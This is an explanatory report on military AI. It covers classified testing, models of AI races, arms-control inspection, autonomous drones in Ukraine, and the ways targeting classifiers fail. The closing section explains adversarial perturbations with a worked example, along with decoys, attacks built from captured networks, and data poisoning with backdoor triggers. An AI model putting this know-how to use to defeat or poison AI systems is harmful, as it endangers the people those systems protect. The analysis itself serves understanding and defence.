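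It is not publicly clear who, if anyone, carries out investigations like AISI's on these versions. The companies probably test them, and the Pentagon has testers with the right clearances. Classified testing of frontier models is feasible. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began examining Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Whether an agent would deceive its own users is a different question, and someone may be testing for that without publishing the results.

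Secrecy has also spread to the government's tests of civilian models. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). An advocacy group, Protect Democracy, sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

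There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. If a government publishes its test questions, developers can train models to pass them, and a detailed account of a dangerous ability may help someone to use it. These risks justify withholding the questions, but not the testers' identities or the standard a model has to meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept the results of such testing "entirely on the basis of institutional faith".

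People with clearances inside the armed forces can do some checks better than any outsider. They know which sensors the system will use and how the enemy jams them, and they can test the system against captured equipment. Their record of finding problems is reasonable, but less good when it comes to finding them early. Even with the Osprey, an aircraft that was not secret, Congress's auditors counted the skipped tests only after a fatal crash.

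The US Navy developed the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, in the 1980s as a special-access programme, which had tighter restrictions than ordinary classified work. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, presented it to Congress as sound. Weeks later the contractors admitted that it was late and well over budget, and a Navy inquiry found that managers had disregarded pessimistic forecasts from their own analysts. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars. The internal checks did eventually work, but they were checks for delays and cost overruns, which show up in invoices. Invoices would not show that an AI classifier had learned the wrong feature.

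Each of the official checks also has a legal or practical limit. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate secret programmes, but the defence secretary may stop an inquiry on national security grounds if he explains the decision to Congress. For the most sensitive special-access programmes, the Pentagon may limit briefings to the chair and the leading minority member of each defence committee. These members can question officials but can't consult outside experts or tell voters what they have heard.

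Military lawyers review new weapons to decide whether forces can use them lawfully, and they depend on testers to do this. They can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it mistakes one for the other. If cleared testers miss a fault in a secret weapon, the enemy may be the next to find it. Partly for these reasons, the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office matter more for secret systems than for public ones.

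### Secrecy between rivals

So far, armed forces seem to gain an advantage in war from secrecy but lose some safety. Its effect on how a rival behaves is less obvious. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of working and a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

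A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility to that rival. A team with a hostility of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while one with the maximum hostility of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the laggard 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the laggard could beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.19, for a score of 0.31. The laggard would then have only a 19 per cent chance of success, but it would take the gamble because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the laggard can't profitably overtake it. The leader then scores 0.5, which the laggard could only match by taking no precautions at all, so the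 leader wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 1, the leader's safety level was therefore the same as its lead, 0.3. If hostility falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. The laggard would then get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from letting the leader win. To overtake, it would have to reduce its own safety to just below 0.3, so it would gain nothing by overtaking. Halving the hostility in this example cuts the risk of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent.

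Armstrong and colleagues then compared what happens when teams know more or less about each other. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Hostility and range of capabilities | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
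| Hostility 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both rows. In the top row, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, but it also adds a one per cent risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

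A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak, because it can guess that it is probably behind. A strong team would take more precautions and still win, so disaster happens only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader will cut precautions if it has a close rival. In the top row, this makes openness more dangerous than ordinary secrecy. In the bottom row, where hostility is milder, openness is safer because a team that is behind has less to fear from losing.

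Armed forces are rarely completely ignorant of both their own strength and their rivals', though Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI developers come close, since nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are. Military secrecy mostly resembles the case in their model where a state knows its own strength and guesses at its rival's. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that secrecy makes races worse, but it suggests that an intelligence report of a close race could be dangerous even if accurate.

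Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this model but added luck, so the higher score no longer guarantees a win and only improves the odds. A state wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 95 per cent when *m* is 10.

As *m* becomes very large, luck disappears and the two models agree. With full hostility and a lead of 0.3, the leader again chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the laggard chooses 0. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that learning their own capability never makes states safer.

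The later model differs from the earlier one on whether a state should learn its rival's capabilities. In its main simulation, hostility is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. Under the earlier model, the risk of disaster at these settings would be just under 50 per cent, whether or not the states could see each other's capabilities. Once luck plays a part, openness is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Cutting precautions no longer makes a win nearly certain, so two states that know they are close soon stop doing it. A state that can't see its rival's capabilities has less reason to stop. Openness also lets a state that is far behind discover this and give up.

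It is hard to say which case military AI resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and everyone knows how to improve it. That description fits image recognition on drones, and if military AI is generally like that, secrecy would be safer. But they also expect states to cut few corners over a new tank or fighter, because coming second does them little harm. Most military AI is probably closer to a tank or fighter than to an atomic bomb. In the model, lower stakes have a similar effect to lower hostility, so they would favour openness.

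Emery-Xu and colleagues also have a less ambiguous result. In their basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but in war both sides field their weapons. When they made the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, the risk rose. Each state still bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but now gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer.

The paper illustrates the model with historical races. The United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build missiles against a Soviet programme that was mostly bluff. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its neighbours did not start a race because they did not know about the weapons. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't test it, since nobody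 measured how much safety each state gave up. The American missile programme is better evidence that the country built fast than that it skipped precautions.

The model's assumption that precautions always reduce performance also fits some military AI poorly, because commanders want weapons that work. The model applies better where the owner gains from speed and someone else bears much of the risk.

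### Why inspection is hard

If rivals would sometimes be safer knowing more about each other, they could agree to limit their weapons and let inspectors check. Coe and Vaynman asked why states so rarely do this, although arms races are expensive for everyone. They found the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

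Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can reveal too much for states to agree to them. An agreement must be open enough that cheating is likely to be detected. But if inspections also reveal where a state's bases are weak, the other side may prefer to use that knowledge to attack. Suppose deterring a violation requires an 80 per cent chance of catching it, but any access that gives inspectors more than a 60 per cent chance would expose the inspected state to attack. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, even if both would honestly keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

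Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits on Germany without inspections. The powers managed to limit only large warships, which their spies could count.

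The same conflict between transparency and secrecy ran through the Cold War, when most arms control agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The two sides accepted inspections when the danger from them seemed small enough, as in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. An analysis published by War on the Rocks, a defence website, concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones if the parties balance transparency against the need for secrets.

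Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be most severe for weapons that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and kept alongside other secrets. Military AI has all of these features. Its overlap with civilian technology adds another difficulty, because states want to restrict a technology's military use without giving up its civilian benefits (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023).

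Suppose two countries agree that their drones will not select their own targets. To check compliance, an inspector would have to examine the software and probably run it on test images, because the outside of a drone doesn't show whether it selects its own targets. The same access would reveal which objects the software recognises and what causes it to make mistakes, which an enemy could use to defeat the drone. The inspector would also have to return often, because the owner could install different software after each visit.

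## How is AI built into drones and missiles?

The software an arms inspector would have to examine may run on a very small computer. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for attack drones, with a camera and a computer board, for about $50 to $100. A pilot flies the drone most of the way, and the module steers it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar describes this and similar systems in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published in March 2025. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

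### Inside an attack drone

The typical Ukrainian-built attack drone is a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. Its pilot crashes it into the target, steering by live video from a camera on the front, which is why soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone.

A manufacturer adds an onboard processor to analyse the camera's pictures so that the drone can finish an attack without its pilot. The processor can run three programs. The detector is an image-recognition model that draws a box around each object and scores what it might be. The tracker takes one box and follows that object from picture to picture as it moves and grows larger. The flight controller compares the object's position with the drone's direction of flight and keeps adjusting the motors to steer towards it, correcting for wind.

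A drone can complete an attack without a detector. Manufacturers told Bondar that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. With VGI-9, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on an enlarged part of the screen and locks on. The drone then flies itself into the selected point, even if the target is moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The tracker works the same way whether the target is a tank or a bus. The pilot can still adjust the drone's course slightly while the radio link lasts. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon.

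Software with a detector can also find the target. The company ZIR System makes a module about the size of a bar of soap that detects targets and locks on to them from 1 kilometre away. Its model has categories for tanks, artillery and infantry, but also for civilian cars and minivans. A drone with this module can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether a pilot has to confirm each target. ZIR told CSIS it was working towards a system that could fly, find targets and attack them on its own.

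Ukrainian companies mostly use small models trained on small collections of pictures, because these can run on cheap chips. Engineers can also retrain them quickly when Russian forces change their decoys or camouflage.

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

A jammer transmits powerful noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, so the drone can't pick out its pilot's commands. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover wider areas. A drone attacking this equipment will probably fail near the target unless it can lock on from outside the jammer's range and finish the attack without its pilot.

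Radio links can also fail when a drone drops behind a hill or building, and the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a fast vehicle hard to hit. Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's drone forces. The X2, a drone from the American company Skydio, struggled in Ukraine. Skydio had designed it to Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, when US forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan.

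AI is only one way to overcome jamming. A drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard are now cable drones, up from about a fifth. According to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers attributed the improvement to modernised satellite equipment. Jamming therefore creates a strong demand for weapons that can resist it, which do not always have to steer themselves.

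When a drone finishes an attack alone, nobody can call it off. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second lost its link 500 metres from the target, it would fly alone for about 17 seconds. In that time, a lorry at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 230 metres, perhaps into a village, and soldiers on foot could surrender. A missile flying at 250 metres a second would fly alone for longer, 40 seconds, if its seeker took control 10 kilometres from the target.

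AI usually guides Ukrainian drones for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 30 metres a second, that takes 3 to 33 seconds. ZIR's module can operate alone for up to 3 kilometres, which would take 100 seconds at the same speed.

Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, and it may be in the air for a minute, but it falls near where they aimed it. A guided drone follows an object, so if its tracker slips from a tank to a car beside it, the drone will follow the car.

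### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most widely quoted figures on AI guidance come from Bondar, who reports that it raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. She also reports that Ukrainian forces can often achieve their aim with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is largely the same finding, because an army needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

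These figures come from interviews, including some with companies that sell the technology, rather than from a trial comparing similar crews and targets with and without AI. The improvement also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed on only 10 to 15 per cent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots succeed on 30 to 50 per cent. AI guidance would therefore roughly double an expert's success rate, while an ordinary pilot's might rise sixfold.

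The standard for success is also loose. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" distance, so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it. The numbers date from early 2025, and both sides have changed their equipment since. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated them in 2026 but relied on the same study. AI guidance probably helps a lot, but nobody outside the armed forces can say whether it still quadruples the hit rate.

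Few drones had this technology when Bondar was writing. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. More models have entered service since. In July 2026 Ukraine officially approved the Kolibri 10 Advance, which carries a guidance module from The Fourth Law, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). The drone can complete an attack after losing its link to the operator if it has already locked on to its target.

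### Weapons that travel far or search for targets

On long-range drones, software may do most of the navigation while a person guides the final approach. CSIS reports that Ukraine's Lyutyi drone was said to be responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. To reach the refineries, Ukrainian drones must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Planners plot a route of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and some drones find their position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. The Lyutyi can fly parts of its route alone, but operators mainly control its final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how operators stay in contact with the drone at such distances.

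Loitering munitions can also take over the search for targets. The Israeli Harpy, which entered service in the late 1980s, looks for radar signals and dives at their source. It meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but doesn't need modern AI, because air-defence radars have distinctive signals. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an early autonomous weapon whose simple tracking makes it predictable.

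Russia's Lancet attacks vehicles, which are harder to recognise than radars because their appearance changes with the light, the angle and any camouflage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Lancet "reportedly" has AI-based targeting and that Russia has used it widely in Ukraine. They also list Turkey's Kargu, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Geran-2 among fielded military systems with documented AI or uncrewed capabilities. Neither this list nor video of the weapons' strikes establishes that all of them pick their own targets in combat. The basic Geran-2, for example, a Russian version of Iran's Shahed drone, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch.

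Some missiles have to choose among targets because the targets move during the flight. At 250 metres a second, a missile takes more than 13 minutes to fly 200 kilometres, and a fast warship can travel about 12 kilometres in that time. The missile therefore has to search the area, where it may find several ships. The American LRASM anti-ship missile is in service, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says it can pick out a particular ship from a group without satellite navigation or a data link.

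Britain's Brimstone missile was built to attack armoured vehicles. It compares radar reflections with stored patterns and ignores objects that don't match. Britain later added a laser mode that lets a person mark the individual vehicle, for use in places such as Afghanistan, where civilians were often close to the target. Public descriptions of such missiles reveal little about how often they select the wrong target, or how much they rely on modern neural networks rather than older signal-matching methods.

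### Interceptors and combat aircraft

The case for automating defensive weapons is strong because their crews have so little time to react. *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukrainian mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Ukraine increasingly relies on interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones. One of them, the ZIRKA, destroyed a jet-powered Russian Geran-5 flying at about 400 kilometres an hour, according to *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (Militarnyi, 2026). At that speed the target moves more than 220 metres in two seconds, so a pilot whose video was two seconds late would struggle to hit it.

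NATO forces fired another interceptor system, the American Merops, in a demonstration in Poland in November 2025. Merops uses AI to help its small drones close in on a target when jamming interferes with navigation and communications. It has been used in combat in Ukraine.

Public statistics on air defence don't show how much AI contributes. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones in September. Russia is adapting, and its Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026). An interceptor's mistakes are usually less serious than an attack drone's because it is meant to hit uncrewed drones. The main exception is mistaking a crewed aircraft for a drone.

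Uncrewed combat aircraft are further from routine use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose data run to 2024, list the American XQ-58A Valkyrie, designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, as still in development. Two candidates for the US Air Force's programme of uncrewed "wingmen", the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. These aircraft are meant to take instructions from a pilot in a nearby jet and work out how to follow them. Such an aircraft could fly with almost no supervision and still need a person's approval to fire.

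### Do drones work in swarms yet?

In a swarm, many drones share information and respond to events together, without a person directing each one. Scharre expects swarms to transform warfare over the next several decades. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and "not really working cooperatively in any way".

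Artem Veselov complains in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) that people routinely call large Russian attacks with Shahed drones "swarms". Hundreds of drones that each follow a preset route may overwhelm air defences, but they are not a swarm in Scharre's sense.

A few Ukrainian units were already using something closer to a swarm. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three to eight drones. Once a person has set the task, the drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. They do cooperate, but on a small scale. Even with eight drones each time, 100 attacks would involve only 800 drones.

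The American company Auterion demonstrated a simpler version for a Bloomberg reporter in August 2026, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026). On a farm in Maryland, an operator picked five points on the image of an old British tank and pressed a button. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the side of the tank one after another. The operator had chosen the target and assigned the points, so the drones had little left to coordinate.

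*NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) argues that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO has to follow quickly. Such systems do exist, so Scharre's remark that drones do not cooperate at all is now slightly too strong. But most of the evidence from late 2026 still supports his view that remote control is the norm. The National Guard's cable drones have pilots, and Steckler's August findings are consistent with this view. In September a report from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), also concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

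Attacks without soldiers on the ground can make the technology look more autonomous than it is. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People controlled all of the machines remotely.

### American, Chinese and Russian plans

The United States has tried to catch up through large programmes. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023 to keep pace with China, with a two-year deadline. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, regardless of what officials promised. Replicator fell far short of its target, so it was more a test of American manufacturing and purchasing than of that prediction.

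On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a larger reorganisation, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would have some of the powers of a separate service and bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth wants to combine buying equipment with operating it, so that troops and engineers can adapt drones quickly. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

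The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A temporary team called Project Agincourt, led by the former Marine Owen West and the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, is preparing it. Vincent (2026) obtained their November 30 memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets a January 7, 2027 deadline for nominating a commander and a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must approve a new command of this kind, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not pass.

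West and Strasiser plan to judge success by how quickly troops receive a working solution, but say that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Speed is easier to measure than precision, particularly after the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Autonomous Warfare Command is also expected to change how the Pentagon tests drones, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Despite the command's name, its mission statement refers to "unmanned capabilities", so much of what it buys may still need a remote pilot.

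Much less public information is available about China. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Jetank, a large aircraft designed to carry a swarm of smaller drones, and the JARI-USV-A, an uncrewed patrol ship. China had demonstrated both by 2024, but demonstrations reveal little about how well such systems would find targets or cooperate under jamming. China's strength in manufacturing is clearer. It has banned sales of key drone and microelectronic parts to Ukraine, and according to Steckler, the United States would also struggle to replace them.

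More is known about Russian weapons because Russia uses them in Ukraine every day. Russia prioritizes speed in its latest models. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said internal Russian documents showed plans to spend heavily on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Zoria puts the planned spending at $12 billion. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it doesn't show how much of the money would go to AI.

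### The military case for autonomy

Ukraine wants autonomous weapons mainly because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Ukrainian officials told Bondar that they hope to take people out of direct combat. AI guidance also makes each soldier more useful, since a new operator can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

The enemy can find and attack the pilots of short-range drones. Greater autonomy could reduce that danger by letting pilots work from further away or leave sooner. The Australian Army Research Centre argues that drones can kill at low cost and "at no risk to the operator", but the second claim is too optimistic for short-range drones.

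Drones are effective. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, published an estimate that Ukrainian drones accounted for 90 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles and 80 per cent of Russian casualties. But people steered most of those drones, so the estimate is better evidence for the value of drones than of AI.

Supporters of autonomy also argue that better guidance spares civilians, because a weapon that hits the tank doesn't hit the house next door. This is plausible when most of the harm comes from missed shots. If an army launches 1,000 drones and 12 per cent hit their targets, 880 fail, and some of those may come down on people nearby. If AI guidance raises the success rate to 75 per cent, only 250 fail.

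But terminal guidance doesn't check whether the target is the right one. If 5 per cent of the chosen targets are really civilian vehicles, the first army hits six of them and the second hits about 37. The second army could avoid this increase by launching only 160 drones, enough to hit 120 targets. It might instead use the drones it saves to attack more targets, as armies at war usually have more targets than weapons.

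A good detector could reduce these errors by warning a pilot that the vehicle on the screen looks like a minivan. The warning would help only if the detector worked in real conditions, the pilot had time to respond, and the attacker wanted to avoid civilians. An attacker who aims at a block of flats will probably kill more of the people inside with a more accurate bomb.

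## What happens when an enemy tries to make the system fail?

A detector can warn a pilot about a minivan only if it recognises minivans in that day's conditions, and an enemy will try to make those conditions as bad as possible. Even without an enemy, image-recognition software can lose most of its accuracy when the weather, landscape or camera angle changes.

### Failures that need no enemy

Project Maven's software for searching drone video learned mainly from footage of the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, its accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022 it failed to recognise tanks, missed objects in snow, and couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, described these failures to The Wire China.

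Distribution shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from its training data, such as when a detector trained on desert footage has to find tanks in snow. In the desert footage, a dark shape with a sharp shadow on pale sand may be enough for the detector to recognise a tank. Snow hides part of the outline and changes the contrast, so the detector no longer finds the features it relies on, although a person can still see a tank.

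An average score can hide this weakness. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of tanks in desert pictures but only 30 per cent in snow. If 95 of every 100 test pictures show desert and the rest show snow, it will score about 92 per cent overall, but it will still miss about 70 per cent of tanks when an army uses it in snow.

The best-known figures on Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data and says Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are more than two years old and don't include how often Maven wrongly identified something else as a tank.

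More recent evidence does not include percentages. In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and by the summer of 2025 the software could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she explains that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she also said that automatic target recognition on the American drones she investigated "has not been successful". She attributed this partly to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to drones from different manufacturers.

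A related problem appeared in a US Air Force test in 2021, when an experimental program received data first from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then from one that looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but was 90 per cent confident in its answers, Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90 per cent was the program's own estimate, although people sometimes retell the story as if the Air Force had believed the program to be that accurate.

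A classifier can give a wrong answer a high confidence score because the score mainly reflects which of its labels fits the picture best, and doesn't reliably show whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. An officer who trusted the Air Force program would have expected nine correct answers in ten but got only two or three.

The usual remedy is more training data, but the Air Force can't film Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, so developers generate artificial pictures from the real ones they have. These pictures help less with angles and lighting that the developers didn't anticipate.

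### Decoys and false alarms

Camouflage makes a target look like its surroundings, while a decoy is a worthless object made to look like a target. Both are much older than AI. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

Decoys work well against a detector partly because real targets are rare. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10,000 objects, 20 of which are rocket launchers. Its detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everything else. The enemy then adds 60 decoys, which fool the detector 70 per cent of the time.

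| Type of object | Number in the area | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launchers | 20 | 18 |
| Ordinary objects | 9,980 | about 50 |
| Decoys | 60 | 42 |

Only 18 of about 68 alarms (26 per cent) are real before the enemy does anything, and the decoys reduce this to 18 of 110 (16 per cent). An army that attacked every alarm would then need about six weapons for each launcher instead of four, and some of those weapons would hit whatever the detector had mistaken for a launcher.

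Halving the detector's error rate on ordinary objects would remove about 25 false alarms, fewer than the 42 that the decoys add. The developers could also raise the detector's threshold for flagging an object, but it would then miss more real launchers.

Early experience with Maven fits this pattern. When special forces in Somalia first used the software, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). It was still useful because people checked its results, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

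In the launcher example, if a person checked the alarms, accepting every true one and rejecting nine in ten of the false ones, 18 real targets and about nine false alarms would remain. But the decoys may fool the person too, and nobody can check the alarms of a drone that is searching alone because of jamming.

### Small changes that cause large errors

People who make decoys have to guess what a detector will mistake for a launcher, but someone making an adversarial attack can calculate it. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error, while the attacker keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the error. The attacker starts with a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*, and looks for the change *d* that makes the error *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small limit.

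To see why this can work, suppose a very simple detector examines a picture of 10,000 dots, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a launcher if the total is above 0. One picture of a launcher gives a total of 1.

If someone randomly brightens or darkens every dot by 0.02, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.02. But an attacker who knows the weights can darken every dot with a positive weight and brighten every dot with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by 0.0002, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2. The score falls from 1 to −1 and the detector no longer reports a launcher, though a person would barely notice the difference.

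Real networks are more complicated, but researchers have known since about 2014 that they share this weakness. An enemy can rarely edit the picture inside a drone's camera, so it has to change the object itself, and the change must work at different distances and angles. Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that a carefully designed sticker could make software miss an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA (2019) cites a civilian example in which researchers altered a stop sign so that software read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

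These attacks are easiest for someone who has the detector. If the enemy captures a drone and extracts its network, engineers can calculate which changes will fool it and test them as often as they like. Encryption can make the network harder to extract, but an army that uses thousands of cheap drones will probably have some captured intact. Without a captured drone, engineers can build a similar detector and design attacks against that, since an attack on one network sometimes works on another. DARPA's *GARD* warned that attacks needed "progressively less knowledge" of their targets.

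An enemy may be able to make a drone fail without opening it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes Scharre's 2016 warning that a system with predictable behaviour is open to "behavioral hacking". For example, an enemy that sees drones repeatedly attack anything with a certain outline can build decoys with that outline out of scrap.

### Poisoned data, false instructions and false signals

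An enemy can also interfere before a system is finished. In data poisoning, someone alters the training data so that the system learns a mistake they have chosen. One form is a backdoor, which makes the system err only when a particular trigger appears. A classifier might recognise ordinary tanks correctly but label any tank with a certain painted mark as a lorry. Testers would be unlikely to discover this unless they used the mark.

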